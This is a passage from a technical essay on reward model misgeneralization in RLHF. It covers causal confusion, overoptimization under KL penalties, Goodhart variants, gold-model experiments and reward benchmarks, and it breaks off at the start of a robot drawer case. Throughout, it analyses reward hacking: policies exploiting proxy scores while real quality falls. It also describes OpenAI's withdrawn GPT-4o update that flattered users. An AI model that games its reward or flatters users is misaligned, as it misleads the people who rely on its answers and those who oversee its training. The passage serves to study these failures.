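Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. They also added noise to the labels and measured how far the learned rewards were from the true one. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels in the situations used to train the reward model, but further from it in the situations that policies reached during their own training. Testing only on situations like those used to train the reward model would therefore have favoured the rewards that generalized worse.

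Some of the failures in these experiments were not bad generalization. When Tien and colleagues hid the food particles from the reward model in the feeding task, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97 to 4 percent. No function of the remaining inputs could have matched the true reward, so the developers' choice of inputs caused this failure. The failure in the itch-scratching task was harder to explain. More data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a working policy, but performance improved drastically when the reward model was given an extra input for whether the robot had just scratched correctly. The original inputs already contained this information, but the network had not learned to combine them to extract it.

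These were small networks with synthetic labels. The results show that a reward model can satisfy the premise, with correct labels and excellent test accuracy, but they do not show how often reward models built from language models do.

Revel and colleagues studied which features of a dialogue raise a language reward model's score. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each dialogue for 19 features. Two were the targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoiler features", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which the designers had not set out to teach. A regression then estimated how many points each feature added to the score with the others held constant. Training on Anthropic's data raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and reduced the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 points, so eloquence still raised the score after training.

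Rewarding eloquence is not necessarily an error, since the labelers may have liked eloquence themselves. Revel and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning. Agreement with the original human labels fell from 74 to 71 percent. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds that the reward model would start to contradict the label rose by 13 percent. The effect is small, and counting these new disagreements as errors assumes that people would have made the same choices after the rewriting.

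### Biases from the pretrained model

In the example of correctness and length, the starting weights determined how the reward model scored unfamiliar pairs. In a reward model built from a language model, those weights carry associations from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built from Llama or Gemma, Meta's and Google's families of openly available language models. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

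Reward models built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while those built from Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized and reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing. An earlier study by the group had found the same difference even between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The top answers were variants of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the probabilities that the original language models gave to these words.

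They then trained their own reward models from the two families, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off and never closed. When they varied the amount of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many did not close the gap between these models and others built from Qwen, a third family.

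When two reward models trained on the same labels rank "freedom" and "love" in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about which word most labelers would choose. The study includes no human choices between the two words, so it cannot show which model is wrong or by how much. One-word answers are also unusual, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer ones.

### Whether "inner" is the right word

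On a narrow reading, following the 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues, a reward model can be inner misaligned only if it is itself an optimizer. A reward model scores answers but chooses no actions, and its task does not obviously require search, so it may have no goal to get wrong. When an email filter lets through an unfamiliar kind of spam, we would say it generalized badly, but hardly that it pursued the wrong goal.

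Casper and colleagues' wording fits the narrow reading. They describe reward models as misgeneralizing into "poor reward proxies" and describe only policies as competently pursuing the wrong goal. Tien and colleagues also distinguish their subject from goal misgeneralization, which they say assumes the true reward is present throughout training.

On the broad reading, any bad generalization from good labels is an inner failure. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) partly supports this reading by treating reward confusion as causal confusion during reward learning and giving the CoinRun agent's mistake as an example of what causal confusion can cause. The feeding reward model closely resembles that agent. In training, "get near the mouth" agreed with "lower the signed difference", just as "reach the coin" had agreed with "go right", and each network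 followed the wrong rule once the two disagreed.

Shah and colleagues require that the model stay competent and behave consistently with an unintended goal, which suggests a position in between. If we substitute "scoring rule" for "goal", the feeding reward model qualifies, since it still scored spilled food below successful feeding and applied its wrong rule consistently. A reward model that gives erratic scores to nonsense strings does not qualify, because it has merely broken down, though either model could misdirect a policy.

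In the narrow reading, "inner" failure means only that a network has acquired aims of its own. None of the evidence about spoons, sentiment or one-word answers suggests that a reward model has aims. Inner failure in the broad sense is easier to test for, because researchers can compare scores with people's choices without establishing whether the network searches internally. In either reading, a wrong score misdirects the policy's training, however the reward model arrived at it. Someone who holds the narrow reading should call the reward model's fault a generalization failure rather than an inner failure.

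### Is over-optimization a generalization problem?

In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert appears to reject even that description. He says over-optimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls, "isn't a generalization problem, but a measurement/metric problem". He contrasts it with overfitting, in which performance on the same task improves on the training examples and worsens on held-out ones. In over-optimization, he says, the model does get better at the proxy, including on the validation set, but the proxy has diverged from what users want.

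Lambert is right about the policy, which is the model that gets better here. It also earns high scores on new prompts, so it has generalized well to a bad objective, which is what an outer failure means for the policy.

His remark doesn't explain why the metric is bad. The same lecture lists sources of error from a 2023 talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, including the reward model overfitting its training set. Lambert also mentions policies that repeat rare tokens because those tokens trigger artifacts of reward model training. These are generalization failures in the reward model rather than the policy, and a validation set for the policy can't reveal them if the same reward model scores the policy's outputs.

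The generalization gap distinguishes two cases that the term "measurement problem" groups together. Suppose a policy has learned to write long, confident answers, and labelers compare them with the starting model's shorter ones. If the labelers prefer the shorter answers and the reward model does not, the gap is positive and the reward model has misgeneralized. If the labelers also prefer the long answers, the reward model has predicted their preference correctly, and any loss of quality is due to feedback error.

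Lambert's main example probably belongs with feedback error. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. The update's training included a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, the update did well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, but expert testers said it "felt off". A reward model that gave flattering answers high scores would have predicted those users' reactions quite well.

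## How training a policy magnifies rare reward errors

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data. The answers compared are typically ones the starting model tends to give, so an error on an answer the starting model almost never gives barely affects test accuracy. Policy training then raises the probability of answers that score highly. If the reward model mistakenly gives a rare answer a high enough score, that answer can become the policy's usual one.

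### The best policy under the KL penalty

The penalized objective determines how large this effect can be. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting probability of answer y. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β)

The sum Z runs over all answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange:

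r̂(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

Substituting this for r̂(y) in the objective of any policy π gives

E[r̂(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

A 1-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by 7.4 when β is 0.5 and by 55 when β is 0.25. Rarity offers little protection against reward errors, because an answer ten times rarer needs only 2.3β more points to make up the difference.

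### An accurate reward model and a bad policy

Suppose the starting model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. The feedback is perfect, so h equals u and any error comes from the reward model.

| Kind of answer | Starting probability | Intended value u | Score r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.600 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.399 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and flawed | 0.001 | −1 | 4 |

If we draw pairs of answers from the starting model and keep only the pairs with two different kinds of answer, 99.6 percent compare a good answer with a mediocre one. The reward model ranks all of these correctly and gets only the other 0.4 percent wrong, which are the pairs that include a flawed answer. Labelers would probably never see a flawed answer. Even if they ranked nine answers to this prompt, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked at a time, the chance that any would be flawed is under 1 percent.

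The formula gives the best policy for each β. The last column shows what the same training would achieve with a correct reward model.

| β | Good | Mediocre | Flawed | Mean r̂ | Mean u | Mean u with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 69.6% | 28.1% | 2.3% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 52.2% | 12.8% | 35.1% | 1.99 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
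| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.03% | 99.6% | 3.99 | −0.99 | 0.96 |

As β falls, the mean score keeps rising, but the mean intended value peaks at about 0.82, when β is near 1.4, and then collapses. With correct scores, lowering β the same amount would have kept improving the answers.

Mean u rises and then falls because, as 1/β increases, it changes at a rate equal to the covariance of u and r̂ among the answers the policy currently gives. Among the starting model's answers, the correlation between u and r̂ is 0.81, so training raises mean u at first. By the time β has fallen to 1, the correlation among the policy's answers is −0.44, and further training lowers mean u. A test set drawn from the starting model can measure only the positive correlation.

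Experiments also find that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well the resulting policy performs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of varying quality. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), which used reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, language models trained with moderately accurate reward models outperformed those trained with the most accurate ones. Neither result shows that rare errors were responsible.

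### A spurious feature in the reward

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes this kind of amplification in a more general form. He writes the reward as

r̂ = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data rewarded, and α is the weight on acceptability. The best policy multiplies an answer's starting probability by exp(αq/β) and by exp((1 − α)s/β). The second factor can favour a low-quality group of answers if a few of them have very high values of s. As β falls, those few count for more and more of the group's average.

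His illustration has three possible answers and sets α at 0.6.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward correlates positively with acceptability among the starting model's answers, whose mean acceptability is 0.743. But the third answer has the highest reward, so the trained model's mean acceptability approaches 0.4 as β approaches zero.

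According to the formula, as β decreases, mean acceptability first rises to about 0.86 and drops below its starting level only when β is less than about 0.008. The damage comes this late because the worst answer's reward is only 0.02 points higher than the best answer's, whereas the flawed answers in the earlier example led by 3 points. An overrated answer becomes more likely than a better one when its lead in reward exceeds β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it was before training. That happens at a β of about 0.47 in the earlier example and about 0.006 here.

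Gans's equation leaves open whether s entered the reward through feedback error or reward model error.

### Low average error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) states the general result that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable value. Fluri et al. divide it by the difference between the best and worst achievable values, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) explains, so the best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. In the first example, regret is 0.10 for the starting model, 0.38 when β is 0.5, and almost 1 when β is 0.25.

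With one prompt and no KL penalty, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret if the test distribution covers every possible answer. Let ε be the average size of the reward model's error on the test distribution, and suppose every answer has a probability of at least m > 0 in that distribution. No single error can exceed ε/m, since a larger one would by itself push the average above ε. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer has regret of at most 2ε/m, because the reward model overrates that answer by at most ε/m and underrates the best one by at most ε/m.

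For language models, this guarantee is nearly useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens, so m is at most one in 10^470. Even with only three kinds of answer, where the average error is 0.005 and m is 0.001, the guarantee only limits the loss to 10 points, when the worst possible loss is 2.

Conversely, no fixed level of average error above zero is low enough to guarantee low regret for every test distribution. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except one bad answer, which it overrates by 3 points. If that answer has probability p under the test distribution, the average error is 3p. Making the answer rarer brings the average error arbitrarily close to zero, but it doesn't change which answer scores highest or the regret of a policy that always gives that answer.

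Marklund and colleagues object that regret doesn't distinguish a disappointing policy from a harmful one. They propose comparing performance with a baseline, the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose that having no answer is worth 0 in the first example. The policy at a β of 0.5 has a mean u of 0.23, so it is better than no answer, though much worse than the starting model. At a β of 0.25, the policy is worse than no answer.

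### What regularization changes

With a KL penalty, a bad answer needs more than the highest score. Its lead must also make up for its rarity. In the first example, a flawed answer with starting probability p becomes more common than the good answers only if its score exceeds

1 + β log(0.6/p)

When β is 0.5, this threshold is 4.2 for an answer with a probability of one in a thousand and 7.7 for one in a million. Errors just above these thresholds add about 0.005 and 0.000009 to the average error. As p falls, the required score grows only logarithmically, while the effect on the average error shrinks almost in proportion to p. A fixed KL penalty therefore doesn't remove the problem if scores can be arbitrarily high.

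If scores have a ceiling, the penalty does limit how much training can raise an answer's probability. By the formula for π\*, the probability can grow by a factor of at most exp((r̂(y) − mean r̂)/β), where the mean is over the starting model's answers. With a maximum score of 4 and β at 0.5, that factor is about 600. A flaw that starts at one in a million then stays below one in a thousand, though training could make a flaw common if it starts at one in a thousand.

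Without a ceiling, the outcome depends on how quickly high scores become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if intended value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it, reducing β raises intended value without limit.

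If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high mean score with almost no KL divergence from the starting model and no improvement in intended value. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. It can raise the mean by about 10 points by giving 1,000-point answers 1 percent of the time, or 10,000-point answers 0.1 percent of the time. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence this requires shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training will necessarily find such a policy, since other policies also get high rewards.

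Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. They then used an optimizer to search for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 points. This suggests that the error is light-tailed, but the theorem also requires independence, which they say seems not to hold in practice. Independence also fails in the three-answer example, where the only overrated answer is the worst one.

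A chi-squared penalty reacts more strongly to rare answers than a KL penalty does. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the starting model's answers, so it becomes very large when a tiny probability increases a lot. In the first example, reducing β from 1 to 0.5 raises the KL divergence from 0.08 to 1.84 and the chi-squared divergence from 0.55 to about 123. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that training with a chi-squared penalty can improve an unknown true reward. Its penalty applies to how often an agent visits each state, which for a single answer is the answer's probability.

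*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. With rewards measured in standard deviations, the bound is the gain in proxy reward times the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the starting policy, minus a term that grows with the chi-squared divergence. The bound holds only if the assumed correlation is right, and developers must estimate that correlation from limited labels.

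### Selection on noise and extrapolation

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates two forms of the law to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to cases outside the range where the correlation held.

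*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the regressional case. Suppose the score is intended value plus independent noise z, and both are normally distributed. The expected intended value of an answer with score r̂ is then

E[u | r̂] = E[u] + (r̂ − E[r̂]) · Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(z))

If u has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the fraction is 0.8. An answer that scores 5 points above average is worth only 4 points more than average, because high scores are partly luck. A higher score still predicts a better answer, so selecting on it helps. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to deal with, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. Here the correction multiplies every difference in score by 0.8, which has the same effect on the best policy as raising β by 25%.

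Regressional Goodhart alone therefore cannot make intended value fall as the score rises, at least with noise of this kind. True reward did eventually fall in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. In its example, the reward model has learned that longer answers are better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers past the point where extra words help. In related experiments, optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

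This kind of extrapolation is clearly reward model misgeneralization, but selection on noise is harder to classify. The noise counts as a generalization failure if it comes from overfitting, but not if it arises because the reward model's inputs lack relevant information. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons of the starting model's answers reveals both kinds of noise, but can completely miss extrapolation errors.

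A third form, causal Goodhart, falls between these and resembles the causal confusion that Tien and colleagues studied. If length predicts quality only because informative answers tend to be long, adding words without information raises the score but leaves quality unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that this will look much like regressional Goodhart in its experiments, with true reward lagging behind the score. Causal Goodhart still counts as misgeneralization, because padded answers are a new kind of answer and the reward model scores them wrongly.

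### Errors that do little harm, and errors that help

The formula for π\* describes where training would end if it fully optimized the objective. Actual training starts from π₀ and stops after a limited number of steps, and this can make a rare error much less important. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's current average. In their simplest setting, where training on one answer does not directly affect the others, each answer has a number called a logit that determines its probability, and the logit changes at the rate

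π(y) · (r̂(y) − mean r̂)

The first factor slows learning about improbable answers. In the first example, without a KL penalty, the good answers' logit initially rises at a rate of 0.118 and the flawed answers' at only 0.003, so the flawed answers' share shrinks at first despite their score of 4. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have a negligible effect over any fixed training time. But the probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so the guarantee is weak for long runs.

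The proof covers one prompt, exact gradients and a simple class of policies. A language model trained on many prompts can also learn a flaw indirectly, because similar answers share features. For example, it can carry a confident style over to a question it cannot answer.

Other errors do little harm because the wrong score is still too low for training to favor the answer. Suppose the reward model had given the flawed answers 0.3 instead of 4. That would still be 1.3 points too high, but below the starting average of 0.80. At a β of 0.25, the best policy would have a mean u of 0.96, the same to two decimals as with correct scores. A much smaller error could do more damage if it raised the score of a common bad answer just above that of the best one.

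A reward error can even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all the others −1. The policy started out more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. With correct rewards, it first concentrated on the mediocre answer and then stalled, because it now rarely gave any other. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moved directly to the best answer. They prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. By the same mechanism, giving a middling score to a common bad answer can delay learning even when the best answer still scores highest.

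They found a similar effect when they trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, either reward scheme tended to work.

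Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, so it ignores these differences. Shang and colleagues tried a version that does not count a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 different reward models and scored the results with a separate reward model. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving less weight to comparisons of improbable answers did not consistently help, so they were probably not the main reason that ordinary accuracy predicted poorly.

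## What experiments have measured

Researchers can attribute a bad policy to reward model error only if they know how the feedback process would have scored that policy's answers. Asking people is expensive, because a precise estimate takes many judgments at many stages of training. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human labelers in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) with a fixed 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT, which they called the gold reward model.

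The gold model scored pairs of answers, and the researchers always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train new reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against a proxy's score and tracked the gold score during optimization. In this experiment the gold score is both the intended value u and the feedback score h, so the feedback error u − h is zero and any gap between the gold and proxy scores is reward model error, h − r̂.

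### A score that rises while quality falls

Gao and colleagues optimized the proxy score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient method for reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. This changes the distribution of answers without changing the model's weights. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the starting model's is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

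With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the average gold score, set to zero for the starting model. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are coefficients fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. After that point, the policy is worse than the model it started from, although its reward has never been higher.

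Gao and colleagues chose the curves by trying several forms and keeping those that fitted best, without deriving them from theory. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to correctly predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models withstood more optimization. With 90,000 training comparisons and a fixed policy size, b fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every reward model size, so only b had to change. Small changes in b can shift the peak substantially. If a is 1, for example, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 7.4 to 20 and the peak's height from 1.36 to 1.79.

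More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for chance. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655 and a substantially better gold score.

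In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

The KL penalty, which most of these experiments left out, did less than its usual justification suggests. Gao and colleagues varied its weight and found that, at any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. A heavier penalty made the policy stop closer to the starting model, as ending the training early would have done. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and PPO already limits how much the policy can change at each update.

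### What a gold model cannot show

One of the published examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy of 12 million parameters picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge". Its choice from 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado. The proxy scored that sentence above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it below (−0.34 against 0.48), which is the kind of reward model error the experiment was designed to measure. The proxy's choice from 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, also above the sponge, though most people would presumably prefer the sponge.

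The gold model has errors of its own, which the experiment counts as correct. The gold model and its proxies are all GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' errors may be substantially correlated. The experiment does not measure feedback error, and it may understate the reward model error in ordinary RLHF, because a proxy may imitate another network more easily than it imitates people.

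The design also doesn't separate bad generalization from two simpler faults. Every proxy was smaller than the gold model, so it may have lacked the capacity to reproduce the gold scores even on familiar answers. A reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons had hardly learned any rule. The fall in the gold score rules out simple noise as the only cause, but it doesn't show whether a proxy learned the wrong rule from adequate data or lacked the capacity or data to learn the right one.

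Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. If that held generally, held-out tests would predict robustness to optimization. In robot experiments by Tien and colleagues, however, some reward models with higher validation accuracy produced worse policies.

### Tests with human labelers

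Two years before the gold-model experiments, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed the same rise and fall with people as judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with KL penalties of different strengths, so some moved much further from the starting model than others. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Under heavier optimization, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

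The judges came from the labeling process that the reward model was supposed to imitate, so this result isolates h − r̂, with real people in the role of h. Feedback error can't explain it, because the labelers themselves disliked the summaries that the reward model scored highly. Feedback error was probably modest anyway, since labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another (73 percent). Stiennon and colleagues attribute the result to the limited capacity of the early reward model used in the experiment and to the small, narrow set of summaries it was trained on.

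"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also reports that its reward models were biased toward longer summaries. Labelers made small edits that improved summaries, and the larger of the two main reward models preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time, close to the 84.1 percent for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people. The average over all edits almost completely hides this bias.

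The same reward model agreed with labelers 66.5 percent of the time on news articles, which it had never seen in training. That is nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another, which was 66.9 percent of the time. This result doesn't rule out failure under optimization, because nobody had selected the news summaries for their high scores.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wanted a cheaper check than new human labels, so they split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two models' scores were close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave increasingly higher scores than the other. Larger reward models,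 up to 52 billion parameters, were more robust.

With r̂₁ for the reward model used in training and r̂₂ for the other, the measured difference is

r̂₁ − r̂₂ = (h − r̂₂) − (h − r̂₁)

Errors that the two reward models share cancel out when their scores are compared, so the method detects only errors that depend on which half of the data each model was trained on. Both models learned from the same crowdworkers and similar language models, so both could easily score long or confident answers too highly. Close agreement between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that either is right, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge the problem of correlated failures.

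Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different points in its training. The reward model's scores predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. During training, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had begun, while in the human test it took part from the beginning. A significant part of the discrepancy disappeared when the researchers used the reward model to score the test conversations, so comparing training rewards directly with human ratings would have exaggerated the reward model's error.

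Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74 percent of comparisons between answers from early models, 70 percent when a reward model had helped select the answers, and 67 percent when the answers came from policies trained by RLHF. It had trained on all three kinds of comparison. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing difficulty of telling good answers apart, but we can't tell from the percentages alone how much of it came from that difficulty and how much from bad generalization.

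One failure from the same project fits the argument better. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were at the upper edge of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were well inside it. To collect the harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the data showed a lot about what to avoid and very little about what an excellent reply to a sensitive question would look like. Even if every label had been correct, the reward model's scores would still have been guesses for the kind of replies it was training the policy to give.

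### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers who choose among existing reward models usually consult a benchmark, a standard set of comparisons with known answers. RewardBench was the first widely used one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

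*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Most are questions that real users had asked chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The prompts test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions and staying on topic, and a further set has prompts with several equally good answers.

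They tested the benchmark on both optimization methods that Gao and colleagues had used. For best-of-n, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers that the same language model gave to each question from seven other tests. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their choices. Choosing among such answers requires little beyond what the benchmark already measures, because nobody has trained the language model against the reward model.

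Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The reward models that scored lowest on the benchmark tended to produce weaker policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the average to about 60, so extra accuracy within that range brought almost no benefit. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint across a variety of training settings. That is sensible for choosing a policy to release, but it hides over-optimization because the results leave out any later decline.

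Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with top benchmark scores, which had started from a different language model than the policy, failed to improve the policy at all on many tasks. The policy also performed worse when it trained on a different collection of prompts than the reward model had. The second result is expected if reward models generalize badly to unfamiliar prompts. The first is harder to interpret, because the study did not compare the reward models' scores with people's judgments of the policy's answers. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF.

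A more recent paper, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), compares two generative reward models with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Generative reward models are language models that write out reasons before naming the better answer. The researchers trained a Qwen3-8B policy with each reward model under the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on the same tests.

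Lai and colleagues then looked at the reasons behind the correct choices. In their example, a person describes a presentation that went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the sympathetic reply but cites the reply's bullet points as the reason. The last two columns give the share of correct choices with unsound reasons.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
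|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A reward model that relies on bullet points, like one that rewards length instead of correctness, can get familiar comparisons right and still reward the policy for adding more bullet points. This plausibly explains the collapse, but results from two reward models aren't enough to establish it. A language model's stated reasons also may not be what caused its choice. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the other reasons matched them.

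Neither of these studies separates feedback error from reward model error. Both measure how the policy performs on tasks with largely independent standards of success, which comes close to measuring u, but neither tests how the original labelers would have judged the policy's answers. They therefore measure the whole gap, u − r̂. Current work often combines the two errors in this way. For example, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a single "proxy gap" between the true objective and the reward, whatever its source.

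### When success and failure rise together

In most of these experiments, over-optimization eventually shows up as a fall in real quality. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where quality appears to improve. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model that uses eight images of the attempt to estimate the probability that the robot carried out the instruction. Sometimes the robot opened the upper drawer instead, which they call a wrong-object failure.

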